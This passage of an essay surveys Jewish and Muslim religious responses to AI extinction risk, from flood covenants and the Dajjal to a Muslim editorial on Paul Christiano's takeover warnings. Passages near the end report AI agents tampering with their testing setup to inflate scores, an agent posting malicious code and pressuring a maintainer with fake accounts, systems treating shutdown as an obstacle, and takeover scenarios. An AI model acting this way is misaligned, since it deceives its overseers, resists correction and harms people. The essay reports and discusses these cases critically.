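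Other writers use "covenant" to mean people's obligations. The Israel Bible's *Technology and the New Babel* contrasts God's promise after the flood with the Tower of Babel, and says that God offers covenant "instead of destruction" and calls on people to live responsibly. Richard Diamond, a Times of Israel blogger, defines covenant as "binding obligations, renewed commitments, clearer expectations". Socken took the idea from Rabbi Jonathan Sacks. According to Jewish Journal's *Putting the Human Back into Humanity*, Sacks believed that covenant gives each person a mission in life. Covenant in this sense requires AI developers to be careful but does not address what God will do if they are not.

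Stephen Spector, a retired professor of English, applies the flood story to AI in *Can We Train This Cute Baby Tiger?*, a 2026 Jewish Journal essay named after Geoffrey Hinton's comparison of AI to a tiger cub. He puts people in God's position and AI in humanity's. God made creatures who became cleverer than he intended, and drowned all but eight of them. Spector calls the modern equivalent, deleting the AI models and starting again, the "Noah Option". He would rather train the models first, as God later trained Abraham's family, but he points out that God could back up his rules with miracles and punishments.

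After the flood, God promised never to wipe out his creatures again. Spector does not mention this promise, although it makes his comparison more worrying. Developers who gave up the ability to delete a dangerous system would be taking a much greater risk than God did, because God was never in danger from Noah's descendants.

God's oath after the Flood may cover more than these writers claim. In Zevachim 116a, Balaam tells the frightened kings that it rules out destruction by fire as well as water. Balaam is an awkward authority, since a king later hires him to curse Israel, but Abraham makes the same argument in Genesis Rabbah 49:9 when he pleads for Sodom. He tells God that replacing water with fire would evade the oath.

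If Balaam and Abraham are right, God's oath after the flood rules out destruction by any method, including a deadly machine. But another passage (Sotah 11a) suggests a limit. Pharaoh's advisers choose to drown the Israelites' baby boys because they expect God to punish people in kind, and God has sworn not to send another flood. The Talmud gives two reasons why they are wrong. The oath protects the whole world but not a single nation, and even if God would not bring a flood to the Egyptians, they could still go and fall into the water themselves, as they did at the Red Sea.

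Neither Porush nor Spector cites these passages, and applying them to AI is an inference from the texts, not a rabbi's ruling. A company that built a machine it could not stop would resemble the Egyptians, because it would have walked into the danger. On this reading, humanity could die out without God breaking the oath. A believer might reply that God controls both the sea and the machine, so letting everyone die would effectively break the oath. This objection is serious, but it depends on a strong view of God's control over human choices as well as on the words of the promise.

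### The warning to Adam

In a midrash from Kohelet Rabbah (7:13), God leads Adam past the trees of Eden, tells him to look at how beautiful they are, and says he created everything for Adam's sake. He then warns Adam not to ruin the world, because there will be nobody after him to repair it.

Jewish environmentalists often quote this midrash, and it would suit a sermon on extinction at least as well. Goldschmidt, Rubinstein, Porush and Spector do not mention it, so applying it to AI is again an inference. The warning makes sense only if Adam can ruin the world and cannot count on God to repair it. The midrash also helps explain why Porush's history of progress gives limited comfort. Survivors rebuilt after earlier disasters, but extinction would leave no one to rebuild.

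The midrash does not prove that extinction is possible. It is a homily on the question in Ecclesiastes 7:13 of who can straighten what God has made crooked, and Jews do not have to accept such homilies as doctrine. God may also repair the world after warning that nobody will, as a parent may replace a broken toy after telling a child that nobody will. It is also unclear whether ruining the world, in the midrash, would mean killing everyone in it.

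The midrash is still a good argument for caution. If nobody can repair a mistake, people should take much more care to avoid it than they would a correctable one, even if they think it unlikely. The midrash is also compatible with the broad reading of the promise to Noah, because God can swear not to destroy the world and still warn people that they might destroy it. Socken reached that position in writing about climate change and war.

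### AI and the coming of the Messiah

The late Rabbi Yehuda Schwartz (2023), in *Geopolitical Tension and A.I*, responded to fears of extinction with hope for redemption. The Jewish Press published his essay nine days after the extinction statement. He described war and AI as threats to the world's "very existence" and asked ChatGPT about the threat from AI. The first concern it listed was a superintelligence beyond human control. Schwartz replied that while others expect Armageddon, people who believe in the Torah expect the Messiah.

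Schwartz's main source is the end of Maimonides' code of Jewish law, which describes a time without hunger or war when people are free to learn about God. Maimonides closes with Isaiah 11:9, in which knowledge of God fills the earth as water covers the sea. Schwartz believed that this was the ultimate reason AI had arrived, and he advised people to "embrace it and use it wisely".

Schwartz called faith a "soothing antidote", but he also asked readers to do more good deeds and study more Torah. The Talmud recommends both to anyone who wants to escape the "birth pangs" of the Messiah, the suffering expected before he comes. On the same page, Sanhedrin 98b, a sage named Ulla says that he wants the Messiah to come but does not want to be there to see it. Zechariah 13:8, which many Jews read as a prophecy of that time, says that two-thirds of the people in the land will die. Messianic hope therefore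 does not rule out catastrophe, and Schwartz's remedy would not make an AI system any safer.

Chabad teachers welcomed new technology long before ChatGPT. *Will AI Replace Us?*, a report on Rabbi Simon Jacobson's workshop "AI & Moshiach: The Final Frontier", recalls that the Lubavitcher Rebbe encouraged his followers to teach Torah by radio in the 1950s and on television in the 1970s. Rabbi Sholom Zirkind, who presents a Chabad podcast about the Messiah, also starts from Isaiah's prophecy of knowledge. According to COLlive's *Is AI a Development of the Geulah* (*geulah* means redemption), he thinks AI can speed up the spread of knowledge but cannot fulfil the prophecy, because real knowledge requires a connection with its subject that only people can have. He adds that the Messiah, who will judge people by smell according to the Talmud's reading of Isaiah 11:3, will be more discerning than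 any supercomputer.

*Rambam's Blueprint*, an unsigned article on Moshiach.com, suggests that machines will do the work when everyone is busy learning about God. It predicts that when automation leaves few people with wages, companies may have to give their goods away, making delicacies "as common as dust", as Maimonides wrote. The economics are doubtful, since a company with no paying customers could stop producing. The article calls AI a catalyst for redemption, not the redeemer, and urges Jews to help people who lose their jobs find a spiritual purpose.

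The Jewish Vues' *AI, Unemployment and Mashiach* reaches a similar conclusion more carefully. The columnist compares two ways of reconciling Maimonides' statements about the messianic age and finds that nature continues as usual in both. People would therefore need an ordinary source of free time, which AI could provide if governments paid everyone a basic income. The world would then study in a *kollel*, an academy where married men learn Torah full time. The columnist thinks this scenario is less likely than AI remaining a tool and says it would require AI to become "an independent actor". AI scientists fear that kind of independence because such a system might not serve anyone, but the columnist considers only its effect on jobs.

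Yochanan Gordon, a columnist for the Five Towns Jewish Times, is more dismissive of the danger in *Industrial Revolution 2.0*. Gordon calls such panic "often exaggerated" and compares fears that AI will destroy civilisation with warnings that a strike on Iran would start a third world war, though one mistaken warning about Iran is very weak evidence about AI.

Gordon's religious argument relies on the Zohar, the central work of Jewish mysticism, which says that the gates of wisdom above and the springs of wisdom below will open in the six-hundredth year of the sixth millennium, about 1840. He applies this to the Industrial Revolution and calls AI its sequel, "a taste of the world to come". Another Moshiach.com page, *Did Jewish texts describe an explosion of knowledge?*, also connects AI with the passage. But the Industrial Revolution was well under way before 1840, and AI arrived much later,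 so the date doesn't particularly support either interpretation. The Zohar bases its prediction on the verse about the start of Noah's flood, reinterpreting a disaster that killed almost everyone as an outpouring of knowledge.

Michael Laitman, founder of the kabbalah organisation Bnei Baruch, made a darker prediction before the current warnings began, in Israel365 News' *Fmr Google executive warns* (2021). He said that people would create AI in the period before redemption and that technology built for their benefit would be turned against them in war. He expected an "even greater collapse" but thought people would survive and understand what had gone wrong. In July 2025, a popular end-of-days class in Toronto, listed by Mayim Achronim, covered what role AI might play in the final redemption and whether a global blackout could happen soon.

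Some lay writers give human action a larger role. Larry Pfeffer, who worked in high-tech in Jerusalem, quotes Rabbi Soloveitchik's description of the creation of worlds as the Jewish people's "eschatological vision" in *Humanity on the threshold of creation*. Pfeffer applies it to computer simulations populated by artificial beings and asks what their makers would owe them. Danielle Sobkin, who works in finance and has done AI research, objects in J. Weekly to treating AI as a saviour. She compares it to the golden calf and writes that people must earn redemption by repairing the world.

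None of these writers uses the strongest argument against extinction, that someone must be alive to see the messianic age. Maimonides ruled that God may cancel a threat made through a prophet if people repent, but never takes back a good promise made that way. For a Jew who accepts this and believes that the prophets promised a messianic age on earth, that promise is a firmer guarantee than the rainbow covenant, because it rules out extinction by people as well as by God. But it protects humanity only until it is fulfilled. Maimonides expected nature to work in the messianic age as it does now, so people living then would still have to keep their machines under control.

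## The Dajjal and the signs of the Hour in Muslim responses

Muslims who connect AI with the end of days usually do so through the Dajjal, the deceiver who will claim to be God. Few say that AI is the Dajjal himself. More often they suggest that he could use it, or that a world full of convincing fakes resembles the one he will create. They mainly fear that people will be deceived into worshipping a false god. The AI scientists fear that everyone will die, but in the prophecy people live on after the Dajjal is defeated.

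### Jordão's four narrations

The most detailed attempt is João Silva Jordão's *The Dajjal Will Need Artificial Intelligence*. It appeared in the August 2025 issue of *The Long View*, a quarterly published by the Islamic Human Rights Commission, a campaigning group in London. Jordão, a Muslim convert and activist with a doctorate in urbanism, writes as an essayist rather than a jurist and calls his study speculative. He asks how a man with a very capable AI assistant could fulfil narrations about the Dajjal "without having to invoke miracles".

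The first comes from Sahih Muslim. The Dajjal commands the sky to rain on people who accept him, while those who reject him suffer drought and famine. Jordão reads this as blackmail, and thinks AI could calculate where a region is most vulnerable and how best to interfere with its weather. His evidence that anyone can control the weather is poor. He cites rumours about HAARP, an American research station, and an accusation by former Iranian president Mahmoud Ahmadinejad that the United States had caused droughts in Iran. He admits that these claims "have not been fully verified". HAARP heats small patches of the upper atmosphere, far above the clouds. Cloud seeding can slightly increase rain from suitable clouds, but it can't produce rain from a clear sky.

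In the second narration, from Sahih al-Bukhari, the Dajjal camps near Medina, the city shakes three times, and every unbeliever and hypocrite goes out to him. Jordão suggests that AI could study underground data and set off tremors at chosen moments. People have caused earthquakes, for example by pumping waste water from oil wells into the ground, but nobody can trigger three on demand under a particular city. Another version in the same collection also counts against his suggestion. In it, angels guard Medina so that the Dajjal cannot enter, and God drives the unbelievers out, so the tremors seem to be God's way of sorting the city's people, not one of the Dajjal's tricks.

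The third is Jordão's best example. In a narration from Ibn Majah, whose collection Sunnis rank below those of Bukhari and Muslim, the Dajjal offers to bring a Bedouin's parents back to life and asks whether the man would then accept him as Lord. The man says yes, and two devils appear in his parents' likeness and tell him to follow the Dajjal. Jordão imagines a device that recognises the man's face, searches social media for his parents, and projects moving, talking copies of them. AI can already imitate a dead person's voice and face from recordings. Jordão calls this perhaps the most evil of the Dajjal's ploys because it exploits grief. But the narration already explains the trick as the work of devils, and Jordão doesn't say why it would mention them if it referred to software.

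The fourth concerns the Dajjal's blind eye. Jordão quotes a narration in which it looks like "a floating grape", but then bases his argument on a "floating nail", which he compares to Google Glass, a small computer worn like spectacles. The nail may come from a mistranslation. Another narration describes a thick film over the eye, and the Arabic word for the film, *zafara*, is close to *zufr*, a fingernail. If so, the comparison is weak, because neither a grape nor a film looks much like Google Glass.

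Long before AI, Muslims argued about whether the Dajjal's wonders would be real. Abu Ali al-Jubba'i, a theologian of the rationalist Mu'tazilite school who died around 915, accepted that the Dajjal would come but held that his wonders would be illusions. He reasoned that if an impostor could work real ones, nobody could trust the miracles of the prophets. Qadi Iyad, a twelfth-century judge, answered that God would grant the Dajjal real powers as a test. He argued that the Dajjal would claim to be God, not a prophet, and that his inability to heal his own eye would disprove the claim. Most Sunni scholars sided with Iyad. Jordão's explanation is therefore closer to the minority view, although he relies on the same hadith as the majority.

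### One man with an AI, or an AI on its own

Jordão accepts that there is "a real danger of AI acting independently" against humanity's interests. He worries more about AI as an assistant to a few people "or maybe to one man alone", though he doesn't estimate how likely either danger is. He argues that a system that understood complex societies could tell its owner how to get what he wanted with few side effects and through steps that nobody could trace to him.

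Jordão also thinks a dictator could take over such a system because American technology companies are so close to the military. He cites Detachment 201, which gave army rank to executives from Palantir, Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab. This shows that the companies and the army work together, but it is weak evidence that one man could seize their systems. Jordão further weakens his case by surrounding it with claims about the hidden influence of Freemasons.

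Like Marcus, Jordão suspects that companies talk about runaway AI partly as advertising. He adds a better point, that blaming the machine lets its builders avoid responsibility. If a company's system killed people, the company's managers would still have chosen to build it. But this argument is about guilt and gives no reason to think a system is less likely to escape.

His last reason is prophecy. He writes that the hadith predict "real-life events which will inevitably take place", and they describe a man who demands worship, not a machine that acts for itself. A believer can accept this without accepting the essay's title, because a man with real powers from God does not need AI.

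The Dajjal would have to control a superintelligence to use it as Jordão describes, and AI scientists say that nobody yet knows how to control one. He could lose control of it as easily as a company could. If researchers learn to make these systems obey, loss of control becomes less of a danger, but a single ruler with an obedient AI becomes more of one.

The narration from which Jordão takes the rain goes on to describe something closer to loss of control. After Jesus kills the Dajjal, Gog and Magog come out from behind their barrier. God tells Jesus that nobody can fight them and that he should take the believers up a mountain for safety. God then destroys them with a plague. People have relied on the barrier for centuries to contain something dangerous, and when it fails, no human remedy is left. Jordão does not mention this part of the narration. It would offer engineers little guidance,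 since only God can stop Gog and Magog, but it fits a system that resists being switched off much better than the rain does.

### Columnists and preachers on deception

Mansoor Malik, a guest columnist for the Turkish news site Haber7, returned to the subject several times in 2026. He says he studied at the University of London and received traditional Islamic training in Damascus. In August, he discussed a possible connection between superintelligence and the Dajjal in *Süper yapay zekâ, deccâl fitnesi ve Meryem oğlu İsa Mesih’in dönüşü* (Malik, 2026), citing Geoffrey Hinton on the risks. He told readers that this was not a fatwa (a religious ruling), that he did not claim to know the unseen, and that he might be wrong.

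Malik was firmer in October, writing in *Yapay Zekâ, Teknolojinin Hızlı Yükselişi ve Manevî Uyanış* (2026) that AI is not the Dajjal and that it is a mistake to identify every new technology with him. He sees the Dajjal's trial as above all a test of whether people can tell truth from falsehood, and he thinks the danger begins when someone uses AI to deceive, exploit or control. In support, he cites Qur'an 2:42, which forbids mixing truth with falsehood, and 49:6, which tells believers to check a report before acting on it. He asks readers not to trust every video and to verify what they share. This is sensible advice about fakes, but it would not help keep a powerful system under human control. A third column, *Hakikat ile aldatma arasında*, followed in November, and its full title again mentions AI, the Dajjal and the return of Jesus.

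In December 2025, the lay writer Haya Ahmad made a similar case to English-speaking Muslims in *AI And The Dajjal Consciousness*, published on the website MuslimMatters. She describes the Dajjal as a master of illusion who leaves people unsure what to trust, and worries that AI and short videos are making Muslims too lazy to seek real knowledge. She does not claim that the Dajjal will take a form other than the one in scripture.

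The looser use of the Dajjal's name has some basis in Arabic. In an answer about whether the Dajjal is one person or many, the Mufti of Federal Territory's Office in Malaysia quotes the medieval scholar Ibn Hajar, who explained that the word's root means covering up and can also mean lying. Some narrations describe about thirty lesser dajjals, each falsely claiming to be a prophet. A writer can therefore call a faked video *dajl* (deception) without referring to the end of the world.

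Of these writers, the Bahraini newspaper columnist Fawzia Rashid comes closest to connecting the Dajjal with extinction. In *عصر الدجل* ("The Age of Deception"), Rashid (2026) writes that when people use technology for evil, the Dajjal or the sponsors of scientific fraud control it. She treats AI as a serious possible cause of humanity's end and mentions the employees who have resigned over the danger. In her view, the industry's warnings will change nothing because companies and great powers keep competing. She also writes that everything AI's developers think and make is in God's hands alone, however much they believe they are in charge. This leaves open whether God would let humanity die out.

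Omar Suleiman, an American imam who leads the Yaqeen Institute, a research and teaching organisation in Texas, connects AI to a minor sign instead. His June 2026 lecture *The Rise of the Unqualified*, part of a series on the signs of the Hour, is about the disappearance of religious knowledge. The institute also published it as *When AI Replaces Your Imams*. In the underlying hadith, which Malik also quotes, God removes knowledge through the deaths of scholars, until people ask the ignorant for rulings and go astray. This description fits chatbots that give confident wrong answers, but it doesn't indicate when the Hour will come, since Muslims have complained about the loss of scholars for more than a thousand years.

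People also use AI to spread claims about the end times. In *‘Deepfake Doomsday’*, Siegel (2023) studied an online network that promotes a man called Muhammad Qasim with hashtags linking him to the Mahdi. According to Siegel, the network uses AI-made pictures, deepfake audio and coordinated bot accounts, and one of its YouTube channels had about 319,000 subscribers. This is much more modest than Jordão's holograms, but it is a real use of AI to make an end-time claim more convincing.

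Headlines can make such views look more common among Muslims than they are. In September 2026 the Arabic news site Arabi21 published *لماذا يظن كثيرون أن "الذكاء الاصطناعي" هو المسيح الدجال؟* ("Why do many people think 'artificial intelligence' is *al-masih al-dajjal*?"), which summarises a BBC report about Christian pastors and the Book of Revelation. Arabic speakers also use *al-masih al-dajjal* for the Christian Antichrist.

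### Warnings against matching the news to prophecy

The first mistaken identification may date from Muhammad's lifetime. Some of his companions suspected that a strange young man in Medina, Ibn Sayyad, was the Dajjal, and Umar, the future caliph, offered to kill him. Muhammad stopped Umar, saying that he could not overpower the young man if he was the Dajjal, and that killing him would do no good if he was not. Ibn Sayyad later complained to another companion that the Dajjal would have no children and could not enter Medina, but he had children and had been born there. By the same test, AI cannot be the Dajjal, because people in Medina already use it.

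Mohammad Akram Nadwi, a hadith scholar in Oxford, objects to treating current events as signs of the end. In *Dajjal*, Nadwi (2025) writes that no reliable information about the Dajjal is "sufficient responsibly to change your behavior or your policies". He gives the hypothetical example of Israel deciding to demolish the al-Aqsa mosque. If a preacher called this a sign of the end, Nadwi argues, listeners would think they could only affirm their faith and pray, when they had a duty to respond to the decision. He also thinks that worrying about the world's last day distracts people from the judgement they will each face. He wants teachers to separate sound reports from unsound ones, explain what Muhammad told people to do about them, and show how to apply this in daily life.

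Nadwi does not mention AI, but his objection applies to it. Someone who believes that superintelligence belongs to the Dajjal, and that the Dajjal must come, may decide that regulating it is pointless. Jordão's essay leaves readers open to this conclusion because it recommends no action. Malik does tell people to check reports, but Qur'an 49:6 requires this whether or not they believe in the Dajjal. Muhammad's own instructions were mostly about worship and caution. He taught Muslims to ask for God's protection from the Dajjal in their prayers, to memorise verses from chapter 18 of the Qur'an, and to keep away from the Dajjal if they heard he had appeared.

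In an undated fatwa, *The Relationship Between Dajjal and Modern Technology*, the Muslim scholar Khizr Hayat responds to a questioner who asked whether the Dajjal would use tools such as AI. Hayat replies that only God knows whether the Dajjal's powers will be miraculous or will work through physical means. He considers technology a useful analogy, since if ordinary people can already do astonishing things, the Dajjal can plausibly do more. But Hayat is sure that the Dajjal's powers will exceed the technology of the time, because people would not fall for something they could already do themselves.

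This last step is doubtful. People fall for faked voices and videos even though they know the technology exists, and a grieving man may believe what he wants to. Even if Hayat is right, his condition would not exclude a superintelligence owned by one man, since nobody else would have anything like it.

*Technology, End-Time Signs, and the Demands of Faith*, an unsigned article on the same website, is stricter. It criticises people who explain the Dajjal's mount, his revival of a dead man, or the beast from the earth through AI and robots. It argues that explaining the signs scientifically implicitly limits God's power. Since God brought a she-camel out of a mountain for the prophet Salih, the article reasons, there is no reason to doubt that he can bring a speaking creature out of the ground.

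The objection is stronger for the beast than for the Dajjal. The beast is a sign from God, so calling it a robot replaces an act of God with a human product. The Dajjal is a deceiver, so explaining his wonders as deception takes less away from God, even if most Sunni scholars thought those wonders would be real. A believer could also reply that God often works through physical causes, as when he drowned Pharaoh's army in the sea.

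The same article warns that modern weapons are "capable of destroying the world entirely", but does not explain how this fits with signs that have yet to happen. A possible answer is that people have the power to destroy the world, but God will not let them use that power fully until the signs are complete.

### What people ask muftis about AI

Islamic legal authorities have answered many questions about AI, mostly about whether it can do a scholar's job. In *Using AI applications to obtain fatwas*, Egypt's Dar al-Ifta, the state fatwa office, replies to someone who often asks AI programs for religious rulings. Another of its fatwas concerns AI-made recitations and electronic copies of the Qur'an. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an article for Jordan's fatwa department, Farhan (2025) asks whether AI is an assistant or a mufti, a scholar qualified to give rulings. Haberler's *Diyanet'in fetva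 toplantısı sonuç bildirgesinde yapay zeka uyarısı yer aldı* (2026) reports that fatwa boards from several countries met in Istanbul in November 2026 and declared that Muslims must not treat AI as a fatwa authority.

None of these rulings is about AI ending humanity. Hayat's comes closest, but his questioner asked only about the Dajjal's methods. A fatwa on human extinction by AI is hard to find, though one may well exist among the many that muftis issue in dozens of languages. Muftis generally answer the questions people ask them, and a Muslim who uses a chatbot every day has a more immediate reason to ask whether the chatbot's rulings are valid.

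### The argument from sequence

A Muslim who wants an answer can try to work one out from the signs themselves, as Salma, the imaginary engineer, did. Her reasoning has four steps:

1. Muhammad foretold certain events that will come before the Hour, and whatever he foretold will happen.
2. Some of those events need living people. Jesus must lead the believers, and people must see the sun rise in the west.
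3. These events have not all happened.
4. Humanity therefore cannot die out before they do, whether from AI or anything else.

The argument appears long before AI, in a saying of Abdullah ibn Salam, one of Muhammad's companions, included in Bukhari's collection on good manners. He advised that anyone planting a young palm when they hear that the Dajjal has appeared should finish the job properly, because people will go on living after that. None of the writers on AI above sets out the whole argument, although Jordão accepts its first step, that the foretold events are inevitable.

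The conclusion follows from the first three steps, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them, as some Muslims do. In 1942 Mahmud Shaltut, who later headed al-Azhar, Egypt's leading Islamic university, ruled that the Qur'an does not establish that Jesus is alive in heaven and will return, and that the hadith about it are not certain enough to make it a required belief. Most Sunni scholars disagreed with him. Ahmadis accept the prophecy but think their founder has already fulfilled it. CDAMM, an academic dictionary of apocalyptic movements, traces the traditions about the Mahdi and the Dajjal particularly to three civil wars between 656 and 750 and to the failure to conquer the Byzantine Empire. A believer who thinks Muhammad spoke these traditions has reason to rely on them as forecasts, but a historian who thinks people composed them in response to those events would not.

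Muslims have also disagreed about which signs have happened. Ibn Mas'ud, another companion, held that the smoke was already past, and connected it with a famine in Mecca so severe that hungry people saw a haze before their eyes. Others expected it in the future. The argument can still hold despite this disagreement, because it needs only one sign that requires living people and has not yet happened, such as the sun rising in the west. Identifying AI as the Dajjal would mean that one more sign had happened, but the argument would still hold because Jesus would have yet to come and defeat him.

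### How much survival it guarantees

Even if every step is true, the argument implies only that the species will survive, not that any particular person will, and the narrations themselves foretell enormous numbers of deaths. In one from Sahih Muslim, the Euphrates uncovers a mountain of gold, and ninety-nine of every hundred people who fight over it die. A Shia tradition attributed to the sixth Imam, Ja'far al-Sadiq, foretells that war and plague will kill five of every seven people before the Mahdi appears.

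Twelver Shia Muslims can argue against human extinction without relying on the return of Jesus. They believe that the hidden Imam is alive now and must return to fill the earth with justice. According to their hadith, the earth can never be without an Imam, and if only two people remained, one of them would be the Imam. These beliefs rule out complete extinction but are compatible with the death of almost everyone.

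The guarantee may not last long either, since Muslims have no minimum like Rav Katina's six thousand years. In Sahih Muslim, the Dajjal stays for forty days, the first as long as a year, the second as long as a month and the third as long as a week. After Jesus defeats him, people live in peace for seven years, and then a cool wind takes the souls of the believers. In another narration, Jesus stays on earth for forty years. On the shorter reading, the last believers could die a little over eight years after the Dajjal arrives. If he appeared tomorrow, that would be within the ten years covered by Hubinger's estimate.

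### AI as the means of the Hour

Belief in God's power allows that he could end the world through AI once the signs are complete, but this does not fit the descriptions of the Hour well. The blast on the horn reaches the heavens as well as the earth, and the Qur'an also describes the sun going dark and the mountains crumbling. A machine that killed every human being would leave the sun and the mountains intact. Such an extinction could be the Hour only if the horn and everything that follows were metaphors, and most Muslim scholars have not read them that way.

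Machines also could not easily wipe out humanity shortly before the Hour, because the Hour comes upon the worst of people, and some of them must still be alive when the horn sounds. The argument from sequence therefore also covers the period between the last of the ten signs and the Hour itself.

### The hidden date

The argument depends only on the order of events, so it does not require knowing the date of the Hour, which Qur'an 7:187 describes as hidden. The verse also says that the Hour will come suddenly, which may seem inconsistent with ten conspicuous signs before it. The usual answer is that the signs show that the Hour is near without giving its date.

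The hidden date is a much bigger problem for people who use AI to work out when the world will end. Even distinguished scholars have tried to calculate the date. In the fifteenth century the Egyptian scholar al-Suyuti rejected the claim that the end would come by the year 1000 of the Islamic calendar, but he argued from hadith that the Muslim community would not last beyond the year 1500, which begins in 2076. Later scholars criticised him for calculating what God had kept secret. The same criticism would apply to a preacher who took Coxon's warning about 2030 as a date for the Hour. Coxon's forecast was about machines, and a Muslim can judge it on the evidence without calculating when the Hour will come.

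## Pride, idolatry and sorcery as Muslim explanations of the danger

Muslim writers who don't discuss the last days often explain the danger of AI through Qur'anic stories about creatures who overreach. Iblis (Satan) thinks he is better than Adam, Pharaoh claims to be God, and the Israelites worship a golden calf. These stories explain why people would build a dangerous machine better than they explain how it could escape human control. Some of the writers accept that AI could end humanity and others don't discuss the possibility, but none argues that the oneness of God rules it out.

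### Christiano's warning in Toronto

The most direct of these replies is to three lectures that Paul Christiano gave in Toronto on 9, 10 and 11 November 2026. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on aligning advanced AI with human interests, and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September. He also helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Geoffrey Hinton hosted the series, and the programme, the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*, lists one evening each on alignment, oversight and coordination.

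Christiano opened by saying he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026) quotes his definition of a takeover in *Driverless*. AI systems with their own goals run the world as people do now, and anyone who tries to stop them is as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover or soon afterwards. Even if they survived, they would no longer govern themselves. A takeover is therefore different from extinction, though it could lead to it.

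Christiano put the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip" if companies built AI as fast as they could, and told his audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. On a podcast released on 16 November, he said the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He had said he was joining OpenAI's board to reduce the risk (Semafor, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, objected that someone who believed the danger was this great would not sit on the board, but a person can reasonably take a job at a dangerous factory to make it safer.

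### Obedient angels and a proud Iblis

The reply appeared on 29 November in an unsigned editorial, the Canadian Muslim Journal's *Humility or Hubris* (2026). *Humility or Hubris* repeats Christiano's remark about the AI accident and his estimate of a high risk of a takeover within three years and a meaningful risk within six to twelve months. It also cites Hinton's estimate of a roughly 10% chance of human extinction if development continues unchecked. Hinton had been less definite in September, when he told the BBC that 10% seemed a reasonable guess but that nobody knew how to work it out. A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), also quotes him as saying that it would be silly to put the chance at only 1%.

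The editors then write that AI could become "either angelic or satanic", though they explain that they don't think computers are supernatural. Angels in the Qur'an have great power and no arrogance, and do as God commands (16:49–50). The editors suggest that AI resembles them when it helps researchers catch diseases earlier or frees community workers from paperwork. The comparison also requires a good master, because an AI system obeys whoever runs it, and perfect obedience to a tyrant would be a disaster.

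Iblis is the opposite case. God orders the angels to bow to Adam, and Iblis refuses because God made him from fire and Adam from clay. "I am better than him," he says (38:76). The editors point out that he fell through pride, not a lack of intelligence, and connect the story with Hinton's remark that "being intelligent and wanting what we want are two very different things". Iblis understands the order and still refuses it, so making him cleverer would not have made him obey. For the same reason, developers can't assume that a more capable AI system will behave better.

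Pride is a weaker explanation of why a machine would disobey. Bostrom's paperclip maker would be dangerous even if it didn't think itself better than anyone. An engineer who watched for arrogance might trust a modest, polite system that had learned the wrong goal.

The editors could also have used the Qur'an's account of how Satan works. In 14:22 he tells his followers at the judgement that he never had any authority over them, and that he only called and they answered. Christiano made a similar point about AI in Toronto. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports him saying that a system working against human control could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against one another. The parallel does not extend to physical force, because people cannot refuse an engineered virus as they can refuse Satan.

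### The tree, the test scores and the editors' advice

The editors name three dangers, and the first is that people turn a tool into a god. They write that supporters of superintelligence describe it as all-knowing and able to defeat death. The editors compare this with Qur'an 20:120, where Satan offers Adam a tree of immortality and a kingdom that never decays. In the Qur'an, Adam and his wife eat from the tree, find themselves naked and lose the garden, although God forgives them.

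The tree is a good comparison for the way people sell AI, because the hope of a longer life is a serious reason to accept some risk. The editors could have connected it to the probabilities they had just reported. If Hinton's guess is about right, people who accept the offer are risking the lives they hope to lengthen and the lives of everyone who never agreed to it.

The second danger is that people will feel obsolete. The editors cite the takeover figures here and explain that AI systems may start doing AI research, which would compress years of progress into months. They answer that human dignity comes from moral responsibility, consciousness, spiritual capacity and the spirit God breathed into people, and that judging people by computing speed repeats the mistake of Iblis. Several rabbis made the same argument in their New Year sermons, but it has little bearing on the risk of a takeover.

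For the third danger, deception and unchecked pride, the editors cite Qur'an 96:6–7, which warns that people overstep every limit once they see themselves as self-sufficient. Their modern example, from Christiano, is a case of reward hacking in the summer of 2026, when AI agents tampered with their own testing setup to inflate their scores. They also repeat his warning that a much more capable system might treat a shutdown switch as another obstacle.

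Reward hacking has a simpler cause than self-sufficiency. Training rewards a system for a high score, and tampering is sometimes the easiest way to get one. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes another of Christiano's examples, in which a Claude agent in a British government safety test posted malicious code and then used fake accounts to pressure the software's maintainer. An agent can do this without having any opinion of itself. The verse applies better to the companies, since a developer that thinks it needs no outside checks does see itself as self-sufficient. The editors' demand for independent safety audits is a sensible response to that kind of pride.

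They write that none of this is "a reason for panic or for shrugging it off", because Christiano's figures are estimates and people can still change the outcome. They also support international limits on superintelligence and want faith communities to have a say. They argue that people must act because each person answers to God for what they do, and so cannot hand moral responsibility to a machine. They call power without accountability "a test we cannot afford to fail", and nowhere suggest that God will step in if people fail it.

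### Sorcerers and a golden calf

Yaqub Chaudhary, a visiting scholar at a Cambridge centre for the study of AI, uses two stories about Moses to explain his concern about deception in a 2024 essay for the Future of Life Institute. He does not discuss extinction in the essay.

In the first, Pharaoh's sorcerers make their ropes and staffs look like living snakes. Chaudhary likens AI engineers to the sorcerers, "extending their will expressed in code throughout the world from the command line". He thinks AI companies hide the data centres and human labour behind a chatbot, as a stage magician hides the apparatus, so that the chatbot seems to have a mind. In the story, God's command brings the staff of Moses to life and exposes the trick. Chaudhary cites Qur'an 50:43, in which God says that he gives life and death.

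The comparison is useful for someone tempted to believe that a chatbot is alive. But it understates what AI can do, because an imaginary snake cannot hurt anyone, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face got into real computers.

Chaudhary leaves out what the sorcerers do next. When the staff of Moses swallows their fakes, they are the first to bow down, presumably because they know their craft well enough to recognise something that isn't a trick. Pharaoh threatens to crucify them (7:120–124). A preacher could use this part of the story to defend Coxon and the other insiders, who also know how the technology works and have contradicted powerful employers.

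The second story is about the golden calf. A man called al-Samiri persuades the Israelites to melt down their gold, makes a calf that seems to low, and tells them it is their god. Chaudhary compares the melted gold to the books, art and music that companies break into fragments to train their models, and he thinks some people now revere these models. Islamonweb's *AI and Morality in the Light of the Qur'an* identifies the idol as human desire, citing Qur'an 45:23, which describes a person who takes desire as a god. On this view, AI copies the greed and prejudice in its training data. This explains why a chatbot might be biased, but not why a system might pursue a goal nobody wanted.

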